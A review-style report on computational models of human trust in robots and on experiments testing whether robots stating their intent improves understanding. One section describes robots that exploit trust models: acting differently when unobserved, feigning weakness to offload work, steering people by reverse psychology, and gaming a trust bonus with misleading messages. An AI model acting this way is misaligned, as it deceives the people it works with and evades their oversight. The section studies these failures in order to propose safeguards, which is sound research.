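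The explanations did not fix the robot's camera, so people seem to have given the robot some of the credit for its useful messages. Their decisions improved from 72% correct to 92% with statements of confidence and 87% with sensor reports. They also followed the faulty robot's advice somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant. People can trust a robot more without obeying it more if they use its messages to decide when to ignore it.

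### Agreement of values

Another group of models measures directly whether a robot's priorities match the person's. In Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot advises a person whether to send an armoured vehicle ahead of her into buildings that may contain gunmen. The vehicle protects her but takes time to deploy. Each outcome has the value

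R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

The person and the robot may have different values of w, the weight on health. After each building, the robot's advice counts as a success if the result was at least as good as the alternative by the person's own weights. The success or failure then goes into the Beta rule. Unlike in the performance-based models, the same advice can be a success for one person and a failure for another.

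In the simulation from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10 units. If w is the weight given to avoiding injury and 1 − w the weight given to avoiding deployment, sending the vehicle is worthwhile when the chance of gunmen is greater than (1 − w)/w. Someone with w = 0.7 wants it sent whenever the chance is above 43%, while a robot with w = 0.5 never has a reason to recommend it. This kind of disagreement did little harm to trust when gunmen were rare, but when they were common, a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot lost trust in it.

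The robot doesn't know the person's w, so it estimates it from her choices. The model assumes that she follows its advice with probability

t + (1 − t) × q

where t is her trust and q is the chance that she would have chosen the same action by herself. If she trusts the robot a lot, her agreement reveals little about her values, because she would probably have agreed anyway. Her refusals are more revealing.

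Bhat and Shi compared three robots. The first assumed that people shared its weights. The second learned each person's weights but kept giving advice based on its own. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. In an experiment with 24 students, where the robots began with no useful estimate of people's weights, average trust was 0.42 for the first robot, 0.45 for the second and 0.65 for the third. Learning people's weights added little trust when the robot didn't act on them.

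In the other experiment, 30 students worked with robots that started from a good estimate of what people in general wanted. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three robots. People were less willing to rely on the robot that adapted than on the one that learned nothing (3.70 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict.

In the first of these experiments, people trusted the robot more when it adopted their weights. They also thought the team performed better with it, but the improvement was not significant. This robot agreed with them on 36 of 40 buildings, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, mostly by recommending what they would have done anyway. People may simply trust a robot that agrees with them. If a person's priorities are bad for the task, a robot that copied them would gain more of her trust without being a better adviser.

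Shared values don't always protect trust either. In the simulation, Bhat and colleagues found that trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. With w = 0.9, both would choose to use the vehicle at a building with a 20% chance of gunmen. But four times out of five there are no gunmen inside, and the rule then counts the advice as a failure because it wasted time. The person's trust depends on how the advice turned out, even though the robot based it on the risk.

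The robots in these experiments did not tell people what weights they used. A statement such as "I recommend the vehicle whenever the risk is above 11%, because you put safety first" might persuade someone to judge the advice by the risk at the time it was given. To represent that, the model would have to let the statement change how the person scores success, as well as whether the robot's values match hers.

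### Robots that exploit a model of trust

A robot that can predict how its actions affect trust can also choose actions to influence trust. The trust-aware robot designed by Zahedi and Sreedharan already does this in a mild form. It follows the plan people expect when they are likely to be watching, and a more efficient plan when they probably aren't. This is harmless as long as the more efficient plan serves people's goal. A robot with a conflicting priority could use the same policy to avoid getting caught.

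Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how deception can arise without anyone programming it. In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds, and each can carry up to two plates per round. Both want plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them. The person doesn't know how much effort it takes the robot to carry plates.

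If she knew how hard carrying is for the robot, it would carry all four plates. Suppose instead that she doesn't know, but trusts the robot to act as if she did, and so judges the difficulty from its behaviour. The robot's best strategy is then to bring one plate and stop. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself, so the table gets three plates instead of four. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while hers falls from 4 to 2. The robot has misled her about its abilities without sending a message, by behaving as a weaker robot would.

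A more sceptical person, who realises that the robot may be trying to influence her, can still be misled if she has little idea how much effort carrying plates takes the robot. But if she is confident from the start that it takes little effort, bringing one plate no longer convinces her otherwise, and the robot's best strategy is to carry all four. A trusting person who starts with the same accurate belief is still misled. Losey and Sadigh point out that such influence can be helpful, for example when an assistive robot encourages someone who has become too dependent on it to do more.

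A robot may even try to lower a person's trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person on whether to wear protective gear at 15 sites. In one version, the robot assumed that a distrustful person would ignore its advice and use her own judgement. In the other, it assumed that she would do the opposite of what it advised. Under the second assumption, very low trust is as useful to the robot as very high trust, because it can steer her by recommending the wrong action. When trust was near the middle of the scale, the robot often acted to lower it, because a failure changed trust faster than a success. People do sometimes do the opposite of what they are advised, but no human took part in this simulation, so it shows what a planner might learn to do, not how often people could be steered this way.

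To correct this, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for actions that increased trust. The bonus shrank over the mission so the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the task later. This stopped most of the manipulation, but the robot still gave misleading advice at the last site if trust was low, because no future interactions depended on that trust. When initial trust was high, the bonus barely affected the mission score. When the person started out distrustful and actually responded with reverse psychology, the bonus worsened an accurate robot's average score from −768 to −833 but raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

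The bonus for trust worked in the simulation because the robot could earn it only by giving advice that proved correct. A robot that can also send messages might find an easier way to earn it. In the worked example, "route blocked" raises the partner's trust whatever the robot's reason for turning, so a robot with this bonus would learn to send it every time. The partner would then trust faulty robots too much, unless she noticed the pattern. In that case the message would become uninformative, and working robots would lose a way to explain themselves.

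Rewarding the robot for its partner's good decisions would be safer than rewarding it for her trust. Akash and colleagues rewarded good decisions, and their controller sometimes chose the level of transparency most likely to reduce trust. The calibration condition in the mental-model framework suggests a related safeguard, penalising the robot whenever its partner trusts it more or less than it deserves. This requires a reliable estimate of how much trust the robot deserves, which a robot with a hidden fault is likely to overestimate.

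Zahedi and Sreedharan propose making the robot uncertain about its own model of the task. It would then have to allow for a small chance of failing while nobody was watching, which would bring a high penalty and a rapid loss of trust. If the penalty were large enough, the robot would avoid building complete trust and keep its supervisor checking on it. They describe this as a possible extension and did not include it in their study.

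The messages also need a safeguard. Wang's templates help because they take their content from the same model that chooses the robot's actions, but a planner that can choose which true facts to send can still mislead. A minimally complete explanation includes just enough to make the plan look best, and its definition doesn't require the robot to mention facts that would make the plan look worse. Designers could instead decide in advance which events the robot must report and what each report must contain, and keep that decision out of the control of the part of the software that benefits from being trusted. Testers could then measure how often the robot reports a blocked route when the road is open, and give its partner that rate to use instead of her guess.

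## What must be specified before such a model can be built and tested?

The worked example supplied every number needed to calculate that the partner's trust ended at 0.74 after "route blocked". To predict a real person's trust, researchers have to decide what each number refers to and then find its value.

### Eight specifications for the flood robot

*A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) defines trust as a relation between one agent and another with respect to a property of the second. On this definition, "the partner trusts the robot" is incomplete because it doesn't name the property. She might trust it to find people but not to cross shallow water. The table specifies her trust and seven other things a model needs for a single search.

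| What to specify | Entry for the flood robot |
|---|---|
| Whose trust, in whom, for what | The partner's trust in this robot to leave its route only for a good reason |
| The robot's actual goals and limits | People in danger first, then speed, the agreed route and battery; never enter moving water |
| The partner's model of them | 80% sound, 15% faulty, 5% with a conflicting priority |
| What each message means, and when it is true | "Route blocked, going round" is true if an obstacle stops the robot and it plans to rejoin the route beyond it |
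| What each party observes | She sees its position and messages but not its sensor data; it detects the stop button but not her reason for pressing it |
| How belief and trust change | Bayes' rule for the explanations; the Beta rule for trust, with a bad turn weighing three times as much as a good one |
| How trust leads to action | She lets the robot continue if she is more than 50% sure it has a good reason |
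| How much trust is warranted | The share of its departures for which the robot really has a good reason |

The meaning of a message can be hard to settle. If "possible survivor at riverbank" means that the heat sensor has detected a shape the size of a person, the message is true even if the shape is a large dog. If it means that the robot has good reason to expect a person, it may be false when the sensor is known to work badly near water. Testers can't count false messages until the designers choose a meaning, and even a robot that sends only true messages can mislead a partner who assumes a different meaning.

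The rule for action must also specify whether the partner goes by her running tally of trust or by her probability that a particular turn had a good reason. After a turn by a robot that can't send messages, the tally was 0.69 and the probability was 0.40. With a threshold of 0.50, she would let the robot continue if she went by the tally and stop it if she went by the probability. The table uses the probability because she is judging one turn, not the robot's whole record.

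Testers could fill in the last row by staging 200 departures. If the robot had a good reason for 180 of them, it would deserve a trust of 0.90. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and notes that researchers usually test this by varying the trustworthiness and measuring reliance. Benk and Sokol object that this test assumes a known right answer and a stable standard. In their example, a hiker follows a tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, and slips. The advice was accurate, but the shortest path may have been the wrong thing to look for. They add that an AI system can change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging it.

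This objection is strong for a real flood, where nobody may ever learn who was in the houses the robot skipped, but weaker for a staged search, where the testers know where they put the dummies. The testers can also define a good reason by the information the robot had when it turned, so that luck doesn't affect how they judge the turn. But if the partner decides halfway through that the houses matter more, the testers will need to record when she changed her mind.

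### Goals, beliefs and trust in PRTL*

PRTL* (Probabilistic Rational Temporal Logic) can express most of these specifications. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik designed it in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) so that software could check statements about trust.

A PRTL* model is a game in which the agents' actions determine the probability of each next state. Every agent has goals, which are broad attitudes such as a taste for risk. It also has one intention at a time, which is a committed plan that determines how it acts. Agents can't see one another's goals or intentions, so each starts with its own probabilities for them and updates its beliefs from what it observes.

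Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the $15 into $40, then either split it equally or keep it all. Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Alice is an active investor, who would invest 90% of the time, and a 1/3 chance that she is passive and would invest 30% of the time. When he sees her invest, he raises his probability that she is active to 6/7.

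Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or a long-term investor. In the model, a long-term investor shares if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active, so he is now certain to share. Alice doesn't know this rule and gives a long-term investor only a 3/4 chance of sharing. PRTL* then provides three different measures of what she can expect:

| Operator | What it measures | Value for "Bob shares" |
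|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | The chance of the outcome if Bob adopts the best intention open to him | 1 |
| Disposition trust | The chance under the worst intention he might really adopt | 1/2 |
| Belief | Alice's own estimate of the chance | 3/8 |

Each value is an average over the situations Alice thinks she might be in. For the flood robot, competence trust would be about whether it can reach a survivor, and disposition trust about whether it will choose to.

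Disposition trust depends on the intentions Bob would really adopt, which Alice can't observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd and describe an alternative that uses Alice's expectations instead, which would lower her disposition trust to 3/8. The alternative is better for studying misperception, because it lets a partner's false belief about what the robot will decide affect the partner's trust in the robot.

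Two more operators describe dependence. Alice strongly depends on Bob for an outcome if she believes his choice of intention determines whether it becomes likely enough. She weakly depends on him if she expects better results from a change in his intentions than from any change in her own. The flood robot's partner strongly depends on it to search houses that nobody else can reach. If she could send the boat instead, but the robot was more likely to succeed, her dependence would be weak.

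Operators can also be nested, as in this formula:

B(Bob, ≥ 0.7) DT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.5) ◇ share

B stands for belief, DT for disposition trust and ◇ for "eventually". The formula means that Bob believes with a probability of at least 0.7 that Alice's trust in his willingness to eventually share the money is at least 0.5. The flood robot could use a similar formula to decide whether its partner needs an explanation.

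Bob's 70% rule is a "guard", a condition on belief or trust that an agent must meet before it adopts an intention. The partner's rule for the stop button could be another. PRTL* has no operator for messages. A modeller can treat "route blocked" as an action that the partner observes, but has to define separately what the message means and when it is true. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) has an operator for public announcements, which it combines with beliefs based on trust.

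### What software can check

Huang and colleagues prove that checking PRTL* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every model and formula whether the formula is true. The flood robot's world might have only a few hundred states, but the partner's beliefs depend on everything she has observed so far, so they can take infinitely many values.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of letters and move between states at random, with odds that depend on the letter. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether some string gives it at least a certain probability of ending in an accepting state. An agent who saw the letters but not the states would believe, with that same probability, that the machine had ended in an accepting state. An algorithm that could always determine whether an agent's belief will ever reach a given level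 would therefore also solve the automata problem, so no such algorithm can exist. The result holds even for one agent's beliefs in a model without guards.

Software can still check restricted versions of the logic:

| Fragment | What it allows | Main restrictions | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Guards, and beliefs about other agents' beliefs, over a limited number of steps | No "always", "until" or "eventually" | At most exponential time |
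| PRTL₁* | "Always" and "until" | No guards or nested beliefs; only one agent's beliefs and trust | PSPACE-complete (needs limited memory but possibly a very long time) |
| PQRTL₁* | Whether an agent will eventually become certain of a fact that is true and stays true | Almost nothing else | Polynomial time |

PRTL₁* also requires an agent's trust to satisfy a stability condition, which many models won't meet. PQRTL₁* could be used to answer a question such as "Once every house has been searched, is there at least a 90% chance that the partner will eventually be certain of it?"

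None of the fragments can express the whole claim about stated intent over an unlimited series of searches, because that would require both "always", to follow trust over time, and guards, to let trust change what the partner does. A modeller could instead use BPRTL* for a fixed number of steps. Huang and colleagues consider BPRTL* the most practical basis for software. They also suggest having agents forget old events, which would be more realistic and would make checking decidable.

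Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, propose building a model in stages, starting with an abstract model of trust, then adding what agents know and their state, and verifying the trust properties. They base trust on what an agent can do now in a specific context, not on its past behaviour.

### Ratings, reliance and predictions

Software can check what follows from a model's assumptions, but testing whether those assumptions hold for people requires measurements. The most common measure of trust is a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on both a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. Scores on the short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Neither score alone can show whether a person's trust is sensible.

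Writing a new trust questionnaire is difficult. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army project that collected data from 114 soldiers at events ranging from table-top exercises to live fire. Existing questionnaires seemed too general for weapons, so the team wrote questions about topics such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. In one group, positive questions about trust counted negatively in the results. The team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

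When trust is measured also matters. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that a questionnaire given after a task may miss changes in trust during it. Ratings at fixed intervals can't show which event changed a person's trust, so *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) recommends letting people give a rating whenever they choose. The flood robot's partner could then record a drop in trust as soon as the robot turned.

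Reliance is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because it depends on more than trust. Some studies measure it with another survey question. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), each extra point of reported trust was associated with about 0.63 more points of reported reliance, but this doesn't show what people would do.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with a system isn't enough, because they might have made the same choice without it. Twenty of the studies therefore had people decide, see the advice and then decide again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance in this way using the switch rate, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after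 first disagreeing with it.

Neither measure shows what the partner thinks the robot is trying to do. To find out, researchers could pause a simulated search and ask her what the robot will do next, why, and how sure she is. They should choose moments when different goals would lead to different actions. If the truck is parked by the river, the robot would take the same path whether it was looking for survivors there or returning to the truck to save its battery, so a correct prediction would reveal little. Her explanation also matters because people can be right by coincidence, as three of Shattuck's company commanders were. Being asked might make her think harder about the robot's goals, so some participants should do the task without the questions.

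A test of the claim needs all three measures. Suppose one group receives messages from the robot and another doesn't. Several results are possible for the first group compared with the second:

| Trust ratings | Predictions | Reliance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | Higher | People understand the robot and approve of its goals |
| Higher | No better | Higher | They like the messages but have learned little from them |
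| Higher | Better | The same | They have no time to act, or another reason to stop it |
| The same | No better | Higher | Something else is affecting reliance, such as workload |
| Lower | Better | Lower | They understand its goals and disagree with them |

Researchers need the predictions to tell the first two results apart; otherwise, they could mistake a pleasant tone for shared intent. They also need to measure reliance to distinguish the first result from the third, and to collect trust ratings to distinguish the second from the fourth.

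### Enough trust for the mission

A rescue crew can't stop to fill in a trust questionnaire, as participants can when researchers pause a simulation. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) therefore proposes estimating trust during a mission from proxies, such as how often people intervene, how fast they decide, where they look and how closely their movements match the robot's. It leaves out survey pop-ups because they are unwelcome in high-risk work.

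Each robot would keep two probabilistic models, one of its trust in its teammates and one of their trust in it. The aim is "satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. If trust falls too low, the robot can explain itself or apologise, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust rises too high, the robot can lower it, for instance by warning about its limits. Before the mission, the team would agree on when control should change hands. Afterwards, the team would use the recorded data to recalibrate the models and consider whether other actions would have worked better.

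There is still little evidence for this framework's proxies. In an earlier study by Webb and colleagues, 22 people each worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a participant's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But a person might also match a robot's movements because the corridor is narrow, or intervene less because she is overloaded.

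A bigger concern is that a task may require more trust than the robot deserves. If the robot deserves a trust of 0.6 and the task requires 0.8, reassuring its partner would produce overtrust. The robot should instead give her more control, which the framework allows. It needs an estimate of how much trust it deserves to choose between reassuring her and giving her more control, so the last row of the specifications matters during a mission as well as in a test.

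### Turning principles into requirements

Engineers need requirements that they can build to. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, drew up a list from published research for MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Several of the requirements concern shared intent. For example, a system must:

- communicate which goals it is trying to accomplish
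- understand its users' goals
- draw attention to changes of plan and departures from goals, early enough for people to intervene
- let people and machines negotiate local goals within a global one

Engineers are supposed to adapt the list to each system after interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. This step is essential because most of the requirements have no pass mark. For the flood robot, "early enough" might become "at least five seconds before it turns, in 95% of departures". Engineers could test the requirement to "understand its users' goals" by comparing the robot's estimate of its partner's priorities with her own ranking.

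The requirements can also conflict: under one, a system must match its operator's expectations in all circumstances, while under others it must adapt to unexpected situations. The flood robot can satisfy both only if it changes its partner's expectations before it turns.

### Separating the message from the performance

Even with good measures, an experiment can fail to show whether messages matter. Suppose trust changes after each search according to

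change in trust = α + β × success + γ × message

where "success" and "message" are each 1 or 0. If the robot sends a message every time it succeeds and never when it fails, the two are always equal. The data then reveal only β + γ. If trust rises by 0.10 more after successes than after failures, the performance might account for all of that difference, or the message might.

The study with 22 people had a similar problem. The experimenters interrupted communication with the robots, and one participant complained that the robot hadn't come to help. For at least that person, losing contact also meant losing help, so a fall in trust could have come from either.

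Researchers can separate the effects of messages and performance by varying them independently, so that both successes and failures occur with and without a message. This also lets them test whether a message matters more after a failure. They can randomize whether the robot reports a blocked route, using only searches in which the route is blocked so that every report is true. To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message, they could add a group that receives an equally polite message with no information about intent.

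Records from robots in use are harder to interpret, because a robot may choose when to explain itself. If it does so mainly when it estimates that trust is low, explanations will tend to accompany low trust even if they help to raise it.

The same trust rating can also have more than one explanation. In the worked example, the partner was 67% sure that the robot had a good reason after "route blocked", and she weighed a bad turn three times as much as a good one, so her trust was 0.74. A partner who was only 50% sure but weighed a bad turn 1.9 times as much as a good one would also report 0.74. The message convinced the first partner more, while the second is more forgiving. Researchers could tell them apart by asking each partner how likely it is that the robot had a good reason.

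## Does stating intent reduce misreading in experiments?

Researchers rarely ask people directly what a machine is trying to do. They usually measure something that should improve with better understanding, such as how often people accept good advice, how quickly they finish a task or when they step into the road. The results are mixed. Messages seem to help most when they reveal something people can't work out by watching, and when people have time to act on it.

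### Showing a robot's guess about a person's goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, asked 25 people to steer a robot arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a blend:

u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the movement the software computes for the goal it estimates is most likely, and α increases with the software's confidence. If the software has high confidence in the wrong goal, the person has to steer against the arm's movement.

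Participants shared control of a robot arm to put groceries on two shelves and sort three items from a cluttered table into recycling bins. They tried this without feedback and with four kinds of feedback. One kind showed a box on a tablet screen around the object the robot had chosen, and another showed boxes around every candidate, with confidence scores. The other two gave similar information by speech. The same software guessed the goal and moved the arm in every condition.

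With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's assigned goal for a larger share of the time. Once differences between participants are removed, the feedback condition accounted for about 25% of the variation in this share in the shelving task (F(4, 96) = 8.15) and 47% in the sorting task (F(4, 96) = 20.89). The robot also changed its guess less often with feedback, and the feedback condition accounted for about 44% of the variation in the shelving task (F = 18.56) and 28% in the sorting task (F = 9.49). Adding confidence scores for the alternatives did not significantly improve either measure further.

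Belsare and colleagues count each change of guess as a correction by the user. They reason that the software and the scene stayed the same, so the guess could change only because the person moved the joystick differently. That is plausible, but both measures describe the robot's belief about the person. They show that the robot misread people less once people could see its guess, not that people understood the robot more accurately. Participants rated pictures as more helpful than speech for understanding the robot's plan, but that comparison leaves out the condition without feedback.

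People's preferences depended on the task. In the shelving task, 52% preferred the display that showed every candidate with its score. In the cluttered sorting task, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

A larger experiment on a similar message found no benefit to performance. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, recruited 313 people online and analysed data from 279. Each person moved a "worker" across a grid to one of four stations. A software "fetcher" had to infer the station and bring the right tool. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third could not see them.

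The three groups needed about the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and about the same time (p = 0.928). The display accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in steps. It didn't add to people's workload, so overload is not an obvious explanation. However, Amitai and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire could have missed brief spikes.

They conclude that the display made the collaboration feel better. The evidence is weak, because scores on their satisfaction scale didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The conclusion rests on written comments, which they sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked. Among people without the display, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher. Among those who could always see its beliefs, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it. These people may have understood the fetcher better without saving any steps.

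The fetcher's method helps explain why. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It committed to a station once that station's probability passed 95%. If the four stations start out equally likely and the worker moves away from three of them with each step, the fourth rises to 87% after one step and 99% after two. A player who took a clear path would therefore get the fetcher to commit almost immediately, with or without the display. Most participants in every group had also noticed that the fetcher followed the worker's direction. The robot arm's guess was harder to see, because an arm moving across a crowded table could be heading for any of several objects.

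Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results, one by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and one by Le Guillou and colleagues. In both, people trusted machines more when the machines communicated their intentions, but task performance didn't improve significantly. Amitai and colleagues also cite a study in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, although the questions didn't measurably interfere with their work.

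### Adding reasons and predictions

Between 2015 and 2016, researchers ran several experiments on how much an agent should explain, many based on the levels of the SAT model. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five of these studies for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles. An agent recommended one of two plans, and the participant decided whether to accept the recommendation, which was sometimes wrong.

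| What the agent displayed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

Reasons improved both kinds of decision. Statements of uncertainty, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, mainly helped people reject bad advice. The extra information didn't significantly change how long people took to decide or the workload they reported.

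These are large improvements, but even the participants with the least information could see the plan. In the other studies Bhaskara reviewed, the simplest display also showed a plan or the agent's basic status. These studies test whether reasons and predictions add something to a stated plan, so they can't show how people would have done with an agent that didn't reveal its plan. Better decisions also don't prove that people understood the agent better. Bhaskara points out that none of the studies tested this directly and that only one measured situation awareness.

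That study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, used a simulated robot called the Autonomous Squad Member, which travelled with a squad of soldiers along a route with obstacles. When the robot reacted to an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about its status, its reasoning and the outcome it predicted. Adding information to the robot's display made no difference to answers about status. People gave better answers about reasoning and outcomes when the display showed both the robot's reasons and its predictions than when it showed only the reasons. When it also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly different from those of people with simpler displays.

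The result for predicted outcomes is less impressive than it looks. The display showed the outcome the robot predicted, and people were then asked about that outcome, so the test partly measured whether they had read the display. A stronger test would have people predict what the robot will do at an obstacle it hasn't reached.

More information sometimes made decisions worse. In a study by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also stated how long ago it had received that information, the benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the added detail had created ambiguity, although knowing the age of information should help people judge it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people planning a route for a team of soldiers and a robot used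 more fuel when the display added predictions to the agent's reasons.

### A cockpit panel with conflicting results

In a more recent experiment with professional operators, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*) put 24 US Army aviators through four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to track a target, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch warning lights at the same time. An automated assistant estimated their workload and either took over some of these tasks or suggested that the aviators hand them over. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would step in. In the other half, the aviators saw only a row of switches.

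Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, harmed multitasking and left the aviators less able to understand the situation and predict what would happen. They recommend hiding it during demanding operations. Their published averages support only part of this:

| Measure (higher is better) | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection | 0.29 | 0.63 |
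| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |

(The figures combine the sessions in which the assistant took over with those in which it made suggestions. The original table lists multitasking efficiency with a minus sign, because the team reversed the scale to make high numbers mean high workload.)

On these figures, the panel improved projection and multitasking and harmed only comprehension. A scoring mistake might explain the projection scores, but it wouldn't explain the multitasking figures. The team scored numerical answers by their distance from the truth, so if it forgot to reverse those scores, a high number would mean a bad prediction. However, the report states that higher scores mean better awareness. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel (p = 0.765).

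The text and the table agree on only one of these three effects, the drop in comprehension. One comprehension question was which jobs the assistant had automated during the previous round. A panel full of workload estimates might have drawn attention away from the switches that showed this. If so, the panel helped people see the assistant's reasons but made them less likely to notice what it had just done. The panel also let aviators adjust how the assistant made decisions, so its effects may not come from the information alone.

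### What the averages across studies show

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because the displays varied so much that the average could hide some that help and some that get in the way.

A larger meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 87 studies and reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. It doesn't test transparency, and the association could arise because skilled people are better at both.

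Even if understanding improves performance, a message's effect on performance would be hard to detect. Suppose a message improves understanding by half a standard deviation, and the correlation between understanding and performance is 0.3. If that correlation is causal and the message works only through understanding, performance would improve by about 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The groups in the fetcher experiment had about 93 people each, and most experiments with robots are much smaller. Researchers who want to know whether a message reduces misreading would do better to measure misreading than to rely on completion times, because the effect on misreading should be larger.

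### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Pedestrians haven't trained with the vehicles they encounter and have no screen to consult. A driverless car also has no driver to make eye contact with them, so engineers have designed external displays that show what the car is doing or about to do.

In a 2017 experiment, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings mounted displays on the front of a simulated self-driving car. Some advised pedestrians whether to cross, and another showed the car's speed. Fifty-five people each made 12 to 16 crossing decisions, some with no display. The displays had no overall effect on how promptly people decided, which the researchers used as their measure of safety. Only 12% of participants said they had used the displays, though 46% thought driverless cars should have them.

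In *Identifying Critical Contextual Design Cues Through a Machine Learning Approach*, Cummings and Stimpson (2019) reanalyzed the same 850 or so decisions. They used a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, to test whether personality and other traits could identify those who relied on the displays. The tree classified 42% of participants as relying mainly on the displays. In this group, people who crossed took an average of 3.33 seconds to decide with the speed display and 3.44 seconds with the advice displays (p = 0.040). They were slowest with no display. Cummings and Stimpson calculate that the 0.11-second difference left people about four feet farther from the car.

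This analysis can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Cummings and Stimpson picked out people who seemed to respond to the displays and then used the same data to test whether displays affected them, which makes a positive result more likely. They also tried three kinds of decision tree, which grouped people differently and were only 51% to 67% accurate. Cummings and Stimpson warn that the choice of tree can significantly change the results. A new experiment could settle the question by using personality scores to identify likely display users beforehand and then comparing their decisions with other people's.

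Other experiments have found clearer benefits. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, report that people crossed earlier and more confidently when fully driverless vehicles had displays, and felt that they understood the vehicles better. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes several studies in which people decided sooner when a car announced that it would yield. Crossing earlier is good evidence that people understand the car only if they also hold back when it isn't going to stop. The review cites a recommendation to use displays only when it is safe to cross, because people may misinterpret a message that the car will not yield.

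The car's movement explains some of the differences between these results. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies* notes that people still use it to decide when to cross. In one study it covers, a display affected walking speed more when the gap in traffic was 20 metres than when it was 30. A bigger gap leaves less doubt about whether it is safe to cross.

*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) provides a more direct comparison. In a test with 19 participants, visual signals on an approaching vehicle did not significantly affect whether people crossed, either when the vehicle was stopping or when it was not (p = 0.933). In a test with 14 participants, signals on a stationary vehicle deterred people from stepping in front of it before it moved off. Pedestrians can see an approaching car slow down, but they have no such clue to when a stationary car will move. The samples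 are small, and some participants guessed without a signal that the stationary vehicle was about to move.

### New information and time to use it

The same distinction accounts for many of the other results:

| Message | What people could see without it | Time available | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot arm's guess about the target | Movement that could fit several objects | Throughout the task | The robot guessed correctly more often |
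| The stations the fetcher still considered possible | Their own moves and the fetcher's response | Between steps | No change in steps or time |
| What an agent was unsure of | The plan and the reasons for it | Long enough to compare two plans | People rejected more bad advice |
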